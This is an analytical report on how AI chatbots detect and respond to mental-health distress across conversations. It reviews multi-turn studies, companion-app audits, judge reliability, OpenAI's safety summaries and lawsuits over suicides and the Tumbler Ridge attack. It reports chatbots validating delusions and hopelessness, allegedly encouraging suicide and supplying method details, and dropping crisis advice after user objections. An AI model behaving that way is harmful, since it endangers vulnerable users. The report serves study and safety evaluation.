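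OpenAI accepts that a message can seem harmless by itself when the pattern across a conversation is worrying. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, in the summer of 2026, its existing safety systems still assessed each interaction separately for business customers whose data the company does not keep. The concern there was misuse of the models rather than users' distress, but assessing interactions separately can also miss distress that emerges over several of them.

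Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. Adding up small clues would not help in that case, because the user has already stated the danger plainly. The chatbot needs to keep responding safely however long the conversation runs.

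Companies can apparently reduce this weakening. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test OpenAI published in October 2025, with conversations of up to 40 turns (a turn is one message from the user and one reply). The August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable. Microsoft had tried a cruder solution in 2023, temporarily capping the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot.

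### The same five remarks, together or spread out

Peart and colleagues designed the clearest test of whether chatbots combine small clues, working with three support workers from a community mental health service in London. Over 21 turns, a scripted user asks for everyday help, such as how to reply to a friend or what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five worrying remarks. The remarks suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, and each topic has a mild, a medium and a severe version, for nine scenarios in total. In the depression scenarios, the remarks concern withdrawal from other people, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep.

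In one version of each conversation, the user makes all five remarks in the 21st message. In the other, the user makes one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The rest of the script is identical, so by the 21st reply the chatbot has the same information in both versions. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations, including some with no worrying remarks, and graded the 21st reply in each.

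Two of the support workers independently rated how strong that reply should be on a five-step scale, from no acknowledgement of the distress to a reply that deals with the person's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower standard in the other three. Spreading out the remarks hardly changed what the workers expected, as only one of them, in one scenario, would have accepted a weaker reply.

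| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested any support, together | Suggested any support, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

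GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. A chatbot that responded only to the latest remark would produce much the same result. Grok 4.3 was worse at noticing distress, which it failed to acknowledge in 57% of spread-out conversations, compared with 1% when the remarks came together.

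Even when the user listed all five problems in one message instead of spreading them across the conversation, four of the six models fell short in at least 41% of conversations. None of the user's remarks described a crisis such as a plan for suicide. Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have prepared their models mainly for explicit statements of intent, which are easier to test for and which trigger companies' duties under the New York and California laws.

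They also point to a difference between the companies' published guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to share information they would want even if they haven't asked for it. OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user has asked for, so a model might answer a question about pasta without bringing up the user's sleep. The experiment did not test this explanation, but researchers could by running one model under both sets of instructions.

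Peart and colleagues tested the underlying models rather than the apps most people use. They turned off the models' reasoning and gave them no system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot. A company's app may add those instructions, memory and separate classifiers, any of which could change the reply. The user's messages were also scripted in advance, so even if a chatbot asked how the user was feeling, the next message was still about dinner.

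Grading only the 21st reply may have exaggerated the gap. A chatbot that urged the user to see a doctor at the 16th message, but did not repeat the advice in the 21st reply, would have failed. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall from 59% to 3%, because earlier in the conversation a chatbot had received only some of the remarks and so had less reason to respond firmly. The grading may also have been biased, since a Claude model did it and the two Claude models tested came out best. However, the grading model's scores closely matched one researcher's scores for a sample of 80 replies.

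More seriously, the test did not penalise overreaction. The support workers set only a minimum, so a chatbot that stopped every conversation to discuss the user's safety would have scored 100%. Peart and colleagues recommend that future tests include users whose passing remarks, taken together, do not indicate distress. Until someone runs such tests, the 87% for Claude Opus 5 resembles a sensitivity figure reported without a false-alarm rate.

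### How the presentation of suicidal statements affects the reply

In a 2025 study by Tong Li and colleagues, which Peart and colleagues cite, the model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested how chatbots respond when a user's suicide risk becomes clearer with each message. They wrote eight sequences of five statements that moved from general distress to acute suicide risk, four openly and four through hints or contradictions. Three experts set the latest point at which a chatbot should direct the user to real-world help. Another four sequences, used as controls, expressed severe distress but no suicidal thoughts.

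The researchers entered the statements into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways. Testing eight sequences on three chatbots gave 24 results for each:

| How the chatbot received the statements | Appropriate intervention in time | Control replies that wrongly identified suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement alone, in a new conversation | 10 of 24 (42%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
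| All statements so far in one message, in a new conversation | 21 of 24 (88%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| One after another in an ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 (50%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

The chatbots did little better in an ordinary conversation than when they were given each statement alone, even though the conversation included the earlier statements. They were also much slower to intervene than when they were given the statements together. By the third statement, which contained the first meaningful sign of suicide risk, they had intervened appropriately in one of 24 cases in ordinary conversation, compared with 11 of 24 when the statements were given together.

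The combined message had an unfair advantage because it included an instruction to consider everything the user had said. The average also hides large differences between chatbots. Doubao gave timely help in seven fewer of the eight sequences in ordinary conversation than with the combined message, Gemini in three fewer and ChatGPT in one more. With only eight sequences per chatbot, the differences for Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance.

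ChatGPT's result seems to conflict with the 3% that Peart and colleagues found for GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own app, which may be part of the reason. Their simulated users also talked only about their distress and were in obvious danger by the end. The users in Peart and colleagues' study never described a crisis and kept asking for help with something else. Chatbots may be much better at following a worsening account of distress than at noticing distress when the user is asking for something else, such as a recipe.

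The preceding conversation can also affect whether a model recognises a suicidal statement. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, into real psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, either at the start or after as many as 200 turns. Forty-nine AI models and eight clinicians then judged whether the statements expressed suicidal thoughts.

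Models from every family became less accurate as the statement moved deeper into the conversation, while the clinicians' average F1 score was 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

The decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation and was largest after material designed to mislead the model, so length alone did not explain it. Repeating the original instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy conversations, but only 38% after the misleading material. The models in this study were instructed to look for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot helping someone write an essay has a different task, so it could fail to mention a warning sign that it would easily identify if asked.

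### When the chatbot's replies add to the danger

All of these experiments fixed the user's words in advance. In the SIM-VAIL audit mentioned at the start, an AI model instead played the user and could react to what the chatbot wrote. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 810 such conversations with nine chatbots, each up to ten turns long. An AI judge scored every chatbot reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

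The scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest when the simulated user had signs of mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues think ordinary supportive behaviour can cause this by reinforcing the process that makes the person vulnerable. For example, someone with psychosis describes a hidden threat, the chatbot validates the fear, and the person becomes more certain. Someone who fears abandonment gets a warm reply and comes to depend on the chatbot a little more. A classifier that assessed each reply separately might label it as kind.

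The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: little risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. A safeguard that checked only the last reply could not distinguish a conversation that had recovered from one that had been safe throughout, even though the user might have read several harmful replies before the recovery.

They also tested the effect of correcting the chatbot once. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The next replies were less concerning than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The difference was small, an estimated 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, but it lasted for at least five turns. A company could make such a correction without forecasting anything about the user, because it only needs to notice that the chatbot's reply was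 poor.

The study's design partly explains the rise in risk. The simulated users were told to draw out unsafe replies, so they kept pressing in a way that many real users would not. A conversation also ended as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 4, are now fairly old. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores, whether Claude models or GPT-5 acted as user and judge.

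### Companion apps in an open crisis

People confide in companion apps as well as general-purpose chatbots. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared the two in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of six products, and tested Character.AI with three different characters.

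An AI model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan. A second AI model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies, such as encouraging a harmful act, agreeing with a hopeless belief or taking the place of professional care. One reply could receive several flags. Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and general models 5.0:

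| Product | Average harmful flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 15.9 | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 15.1 | 93% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% |

Companion apps and general models overlap more than their two averages suggest. Grok 4.3, a general model, had as many flags as the companion app Replika, and without it the general models would average about 2.7. A character's label can also mislead, since the "Therapist" character had the highest share of conversations with five or more flags.

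The chatbots' responses to distress were a bigger problem than their failures to recognise it. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 83% of its conversations had five or more harmful flags. When users had suicidal thoughts, the companion apps listened without judgement fairly often, but they were far less likely than the general models to refer users to crisis help (5.4% compared with 82.9%). A test of recognition alone would have made some of these products look much safer than they were.

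The products also diverged as the danger increased. When the simulated user had a plan rather than only suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 flags to 1.3, while Replika's rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1. These increases are the opposite of what a safeguard should produce, and a lower threshold would not fix them because the user had already made the danger explicit.

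The exact numbers may be inaccurate, because the six experts who reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. Liao and colleagues warn that GPT-5.4 may have flagged these behaviours more readily once a conversation included an explicit plan. That could explain some of the rise for Replika and Grok, but GPT-5.5's score fell under the same judge. The gap between 15.9 flags and 1.4 is also much too wide for small grading errors to explain.

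### OpenAI's safety summaries

Even a chatbot that combines every clue in a conversation may lose those clues when the user starts a new one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company addresses this with safety summaries. These are short factual notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about earlier parts of a user's conversations that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the relevant notes. It might then refuse to provide a detail that would have seemed harmless without the notes, or try to calm the situation.

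OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time, but doesn't say how long. It also says it doesn't use them as general memory or to personalise replies. So far the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out most of what the psychosis and domestic abuse scenarios tested.

The length of that period matters because risk changes quickly. In the surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues, a rating of suicidal desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours. A note from last night may therefore reflect the user's state today, but after a month it mostly shows that the user has had suicidal thoughts before. That history is still useful, though ChatGPT should not treat the user as if the crisis were continuing.

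The notes do not remove the problem of thresholds either, because the model must first decide that a conversation contains something worth recording. If a user mentions one minor problem in each of five conversations, the model may record none of them. The threshold for writing a private note can be much lower than the one for alerting a relative, though, because an unnecessary note does less harm. It still does some harm, since the notes are sensitive and some contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy.

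OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, the gain was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It does not publish the rates before or after. If these are relative gains, they are compatible with very different levels of safety:

| Safe replies before the update | After a 50% gain | After a 39% gain |
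|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 60% | 90% | 83% |

A 50% gain in safe replies could leave ChatGPT replying unsafely in 70% of these test conversations or in 10%, depending on its starting rate. The starting rate of safe replies can't have been above 67%, because a 50% gain would then take it over 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT was failing at least a third of these tests before the update.

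OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so ChatGPT would presumably do better in typical conversations. The company also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that they did not make ChatGPT noticeably overcautious. But it does not report how often ChatGPT became cautious with someone who was in no danger. Peart and colleagues ran their tests after the announcement, but they used GPT-5.5 outside ChatGPT and all five remarks came in one conversation, so the model's 3% does not show that the summaries fail.

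### Who decides whether a reply is safe

All these percentages depend on a judgement of what makes a good reply, and experts do not fully agree on that. Peart and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kiana Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. The psychiatrists' ratings agreed poorly, which reflected their different clinical approaches. Some put safety first, while others prioritised keeping the person engaged or cultural context. A reply that immediately gives a helpline number might get a high mark from one psychiatrist and a low one from another.

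Clinicians agree more when they have detailed rules. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six of the company's clinicians used the test's scoring guide to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge using the same guide reached 0.81 agreement with the clinicians' majority view.

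This is good evidence that an AI judge can apply a set of rules about as consistently as clinicians can, but weaker evidence that the rules are right, because the judge and the clinicians all used the same ones. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between rating the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and rating it as potentially very harmful.

Each of the four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tried also missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful. In half of the 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the main AI judge found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

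The simulated users are a bigger weakness when the distress emerges gradually. The researchers told some to be open about their suicidal thoughts and others to reveal little, but the clinicians' impression of how much a user disclosed matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. A test meant to include guarded users may therefore contain fewer of them than intended, or make them less guarded, and risk is hardest to recognise in guarded people.

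Clinicians agreed less with each other in SIM-VAIL. When 27 of them rated how concerning individual replies were, the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41. The AI judge's correlation with a clinician was 0.49. The judge did as well as another clinician would, but that is a low standard for judging whether a single reply is safe. Ratings averaged over hundreds of conversations are more reliable.

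Safety ratings can also change with what the rater is told about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score answers to questions about health and money on a seven-point scale, with and without a description of the person asking. Without a description, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the description was of a highly vulnerable person, for instance someone isolated, in debt and chronically ill, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

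Kempermann and colleagues tested whether it helps for users to explain their circumstances. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question improved the answers but did not close the gap, even when professionals had chosen the facts most relevant to safety. No clinician or financial adviser checked the scores, and a judge given a list of hardships may mark an answer down simply because it associates vulnerability with harm. The topics also did not include suicide. Still, the result casts doubt on safety scores from judges given no information about the user beyond the conversation, as in most of these tests.

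Morrin argues that even a perfect reading of the conversation would not be enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Tests should also record what happens to the person, including whether they become more certain of a false belief, want to keep chatting, or sleep badly that night. For serious harm, Morrin proposes that users donate their conversations and let researchers link them to health records of self-harm and hospital admissions. This would require careful consent and strict limits on access, but it could show whether the replies clinicians rate highly are the ones that keep people safer.

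## Whether warning signs were missed or not acted on in chatbot deaths

Morrin proposes linking large numbers of chatbot conversations to health records, but nobody has done this yet, so lawsuits are the main source of detail about deaths that followed chatbot use. Relatives sometimes find months of conversations on a phone or computer, which is a fuller record than most suicide researchers get. But a complaint gives only one side's case and usually quotes only part of that record.

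The table gives the families' answers to four questions that help locate what went wrong in four deaths: whether the person gave a sign of danger, whether the chatbot or its safety software recognised it, whether any action followed, and whether the chatbot itself increased the danger. All of the answers are allegations, and the companies dispute much of what they imply.

| Case | Sign | Recognition | What followed | Chatbot's alleged part |
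|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (boy of 14, died February 2024) | Told a character about suicidal thoughts | The character kept returning to the subject | No crisis message | Drew him into an intense attachment |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (boy of 16, died April 2025) | Mentioned suicide 213 times | Software flagged 377 messages | Crisis resources at times, but no conversation stopped | Encouraged him and gave information about methods |
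| *Carrier v. OpenAI* (woman of 24, died July 2025) | Described suicidal thoughts over 16 months | The chatbot responded to them, but no human reviewed them | Suggested crisis lines, then criticised them | Validated her hopelessness and turned her against her partner |
| *Gavalas v. Google* (man of 36, died October 2025) | Showed delusions, then talked about dying | No self-harm detection | No human stepped in | Built up the delusions and encouraged his death |

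### The messages OpenAI's software allegedly flagged

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

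If these figures are right, where the threshold was set was not the main problem. Adam would have crossed even a 90% threshold 23 times, yet his parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. OpenAI would not have alerted the police at a higher score either. It said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, because of users' privacy. It introduced parental controls and its Trusted Contact feature after Adam's death.

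The last image Adam uploaded supports the worry about checks that assess only the present moment. It showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. A safeguard based only on that score would have flagged nothing on the night he died, despite months of explicit messages.

Using his history would have helped, but only if the program counted worrying messages instead of tracking their share. The Raines allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a few dozen means about 36 messages, that is about 250 a week, and two or three weekly flags would be about 1% of them. In April, 20 flags out of 2,100 weekly messages is also about 1%. The share might therefore have shown no change even though the number of flags rose eightfold.

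The Raines also cite OpenAI's claim that its software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure means little by itself, because if two in every thousand messages concerned self-harm, a program that never flagged anything would also be 99.8% accurate.

The Raines allege that the software produced these scores in real time, but they do not explain how their lawyers obtained them. OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside developers, so someone could have run the messages through it after Adam's death. In that case, the scores would show only that OpenAI could have had a warning, not that it had one and did not act on it.

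The Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened a protection that once applied to everyone. They say ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly instructed it to give users space to feel heard instead, and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose steeply after that. The timing fits his parents' account but doesn't prove it, since a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used ChatGPT more anyway.

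### Sixteen months of signs

Alice Carrier was a web developer in Montreal with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. Her mother, Kristie, sued in June 2026. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) is unusual because it credits ChatGPT with responding well at first:

| Date | What Alice wrote | ChatGPT's alleged response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, then said she wanted to die | Suggested a trusted person, a crisis line, therapy and a safety plan |
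| January 2025 | Wanted to hurt herself after a breakup | Encouraged her to seek human contact |
| 1 June 2025 | Was considering ways to kill herself | Offered to "sit in the darkness" with her |
| 1 July 2025 | Had wanted to attempt suicide the day before | Suggested a crisis line, then agreed with her criticisms of such lines |
| 2 July 2025 | Feared that her partner would end the relationship | Criticised the partner and did not suggest outside help |

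She had also asked about suicide methods in April 2025. The chatbot detected some of these signs, since it offered crisis lines more than once. But The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's safety systems never flagged any of the conversations for human review, although Alice had mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. The chatbot's replies were allegedly the only response. In the Raine case, by contrast, the safety software allegedly raised flags that nobody acted on.

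The timeline also shows how hard it is to forecast from these signs. A researcher testing a 90-day forecast would count the March 2024 warning as a false alarm, because Alice lived for another 16 months. A forecast based on the question about methods in April 2025 would count as correct, because she died 76 days later. Both messages were equally good reasons to offer help.

Alice's last conversation began just before four in the afternoon, and she died within hours. A friend who knew she was struggling had been on the way to visit but found that her bus pass had expired, which no risk score could have taken into account. The friend offered to take a taxi, but Alice didn't want to inconvenience her and told her not to come.

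Kristie Carrier wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. Automatic endings might have stopped the harmful replies in July 2025, but would also have cut off the good advice in March 2024. Morrin notes that patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to do worse, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt a caller's recovery. These findings don't come from chatbots, but they are reasons to test automatic endings before requiring them.

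### Character.AI and Gemini

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, he had become deeply attached to a character based on a television fantasy series and told it about his suicidal thoughts, but no message directed him to a crisis line. Around the time of the lawsuit, the company announced a pop-up that would direct users to one when they typed certain phrases. Sewell's alleged messages were explicit enough that even a simple phrase detector might have caught them, though it is unclear whether he would have contacted the crisis line.

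In a different kind of case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued Google in March 2026. He alleges that Gemini, Google's chatbot, convinced his son that it was conscious and was his wife, and eventually encouraged him to die so he could join it. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be true. A helpline number is a weak response to a delusion, because someone who believes he is about to join his wife may not think he is in crisis.

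In a second suit over Gemini, a North Carolina couple accuse Google of negligently rolling out the chatbot on school laptops. They allege that it "coached" their 13-year-old daughter, who they say was previously healthy, in planning a suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) also says the case is about planning a suicide, so the case should not be counted as a death.

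Some families say there were no warning signs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

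If that account is right, a forecast based on medical records would have rated Mathias as very low risk. Any sign would have been in the conversations, but a detector that flagged every teenager who wrote about whether life is worth living would flag a great many who were fine. Mathias may still have had earlier difficulties without anyone knowing, since about half or more of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody.

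### Why OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented decision about a referral threshold concerns violence towards others. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after its software and investigators found conversations about violence. On 10 February 2026, that person killed eight people in the town, most of them at a school.

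The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account in 2025 and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to. OpenAI later confirmed that it had considered a referral but said the conversations had not met its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also argued that referring too many people could distress young users and their families and intrude on their privacy.

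In this case OpenAI clearly recognised a warning sign and acted on it by banning the account. The failure, if there was one, was in not also calling the police. The threshold for doing that was very hard to meet because it included the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months later, so OpenAI may well have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. A test of present danger cannot identify someone who becomes dangerous months later, and the ban also removed OpenAI's main way of noticing a change. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

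In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it no longer required a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it would consider a referral. It said it would refer the same account under the new rules, and it promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. The Straits Times describes the current standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with mental health experts helping to assess borderline cases. This wording is close to the old standard, so the effect of the change depends largely on how staff apply it.

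Looser criteria will produce more false alarms. Suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one belongs to a future attacker. By the decision formula used earlier for clinics, referring all 5,000 to the police is worthwhile only if the benefit of referring the attacker is at least about 5,000 times the burden on each harmless user. That is plausible if the police only check each name against their records, but much less so if they send armed officers to every home.

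A records check might have been useful in Tumbler Ridge. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said its officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which were later returned to their owner. OpenAI's knowledge of the conversations and the police's knowledge of the household were better evidence together than either was alone. But the police already had serious reasons for concern, and nobody can know whether one more would have changed what they did.

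McLauchlan (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* that the Canadian government has since introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to build in crisis intervention for possible self-harm, suicide or violence.

### How the companies defend themselves

In its court filing in the Raine case, OpenAI's main defence is that a full reading of Adam's conversations shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It has also argued that he misused the product in breach of its terms.

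MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement in its filing that Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to others, including people he trusted, in the days and weeks before he died. But his parents' complaint alleges that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it, ChatGPT urged him not to.

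The number of referrals does not settle the dispute. Fortune (2025) reported the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. A chatbot could give a hundred good replies and still give a dangerous one on the last night. The Raines' count of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide (1,275, about six times as many as Adam's) does not settle it either, because ChatGPT's replies were probably longer than his messages and every reply that named a suicide helpline would add to the total.

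In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also objects that the Raines' original complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The objection to selective quotation is fair for any complaint, but it applies equally to a company that selects its chatbot's hundred best replies.

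Responding to Alice Carrier's death, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT she used is no longer available. That is relevant to whether today's users are safe, but it does not show whether the old version was safe.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Nobody forecasts rare violence well, so the first claim is reasonable when the user has not revealed a plan. It would be much weaker in a case like Adam's, where the user had allegedly stated his intentions many times.

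### Where the lawsuits stand in December 2026

No court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a death in any of the cases described here. Google and Character Technologies settled the Garcia case and several similar ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

Most of the suits against OpenAI over suicide are now in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Kristie Carrier's lawyers counted 18 by June 2026, brought by the families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it. More have followed, and Tech Justice Law expects three cases from October to join them, including the Habib case. In the other two, the plaintiffs are alive and say ChatGPT made them psychotic.

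States have also begun to sue OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of these eight states' claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Such consumer protection cases may depend on what a company told the public about safety, so a state could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

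Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In court papers, the company attributed the filing to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owes more than $50 million and plans an auction with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. If the final price is close to the opening bid, families who have not settled may recover very little even if they win.

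The sale also raises a privacy problem, because a buyer might acquire conversations in which people told these characters about their suicidal thoughts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and users' data.

### Why these cases cannot show how often chatbots do harm

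People who die by suicide will often have used a popular chatbot, whether or not it affected them. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the rough rate used earlier for the general population, about 80,000 would die in a year, or about 1,500 a week. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but it is certainly large.

If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. Nobody could tell which was happening by reading legal complaints, because the families of people who survived have no reason to sue. In the Mental Health UK poll, more users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis than said one had triggered suicidal thoughts, but those who reported being helped would not appear in court files.

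Hindsight also makes the signs look more distinctive than they were. Even if all 1,500 weekly deaths were among the roughly 1.2 million people a week who showed explicit signs, only about one in 800 of those people would die that week. Adam's pattern of messages was probably much rarer than a single explicit sign, but only OpenAI has data on how many living users had 20 flagged messages in a week. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many families a company would have alerted to reach his.

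Lawyers' choice of cases also skews the sample. A case is easier to bring when the user wrote openly about suicide and the chatbot replied badly, so lawsuits will include few people who hid their distress or gave only faint hints. The table therefore doesn't show that companies usually notice danger and then fail to act, because many of the signs they miss may never come up in court.

Individual cases are much better evidence of how a safeguard can fail than of how often it does. If the transcripts are genuine, a single conversation is enough to show that a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and then, after one objection, agree that crisis lines are dangerous. OpenAI does not need to know how common this failure is before fixing it.

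### When the chatbot is part of the risk

A chatbot's replies can change the state of the person it is talking to, so a forecast that treats the user's risk as separate from the product leaves out one of the causes of that risk.

A small model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each day, a person keeps 80% of the previous day's distress, and ordinary stress adds one point. Distress settles where the point gained equals the 20% lost, which is at 5 points. Now let the day's conversations with a chatbot change how much distress carries over:

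| Effect of the conversations | Distress carried over each day | Where distress settles |
|---|---|---|
| Calming | 70% | 3.3 points |
| None | 80% | 5 points |
| Slightly harmful | 90% | 10 points |
| More harmful | 100% | Never settles, and rises by a point a day |

The person and the daily stress are the same in every row. A forecast based only on the person would predict 5 points each time and be wrong whenever the chatbot had any effect. Collecting more facts about the person's past would not correct it.

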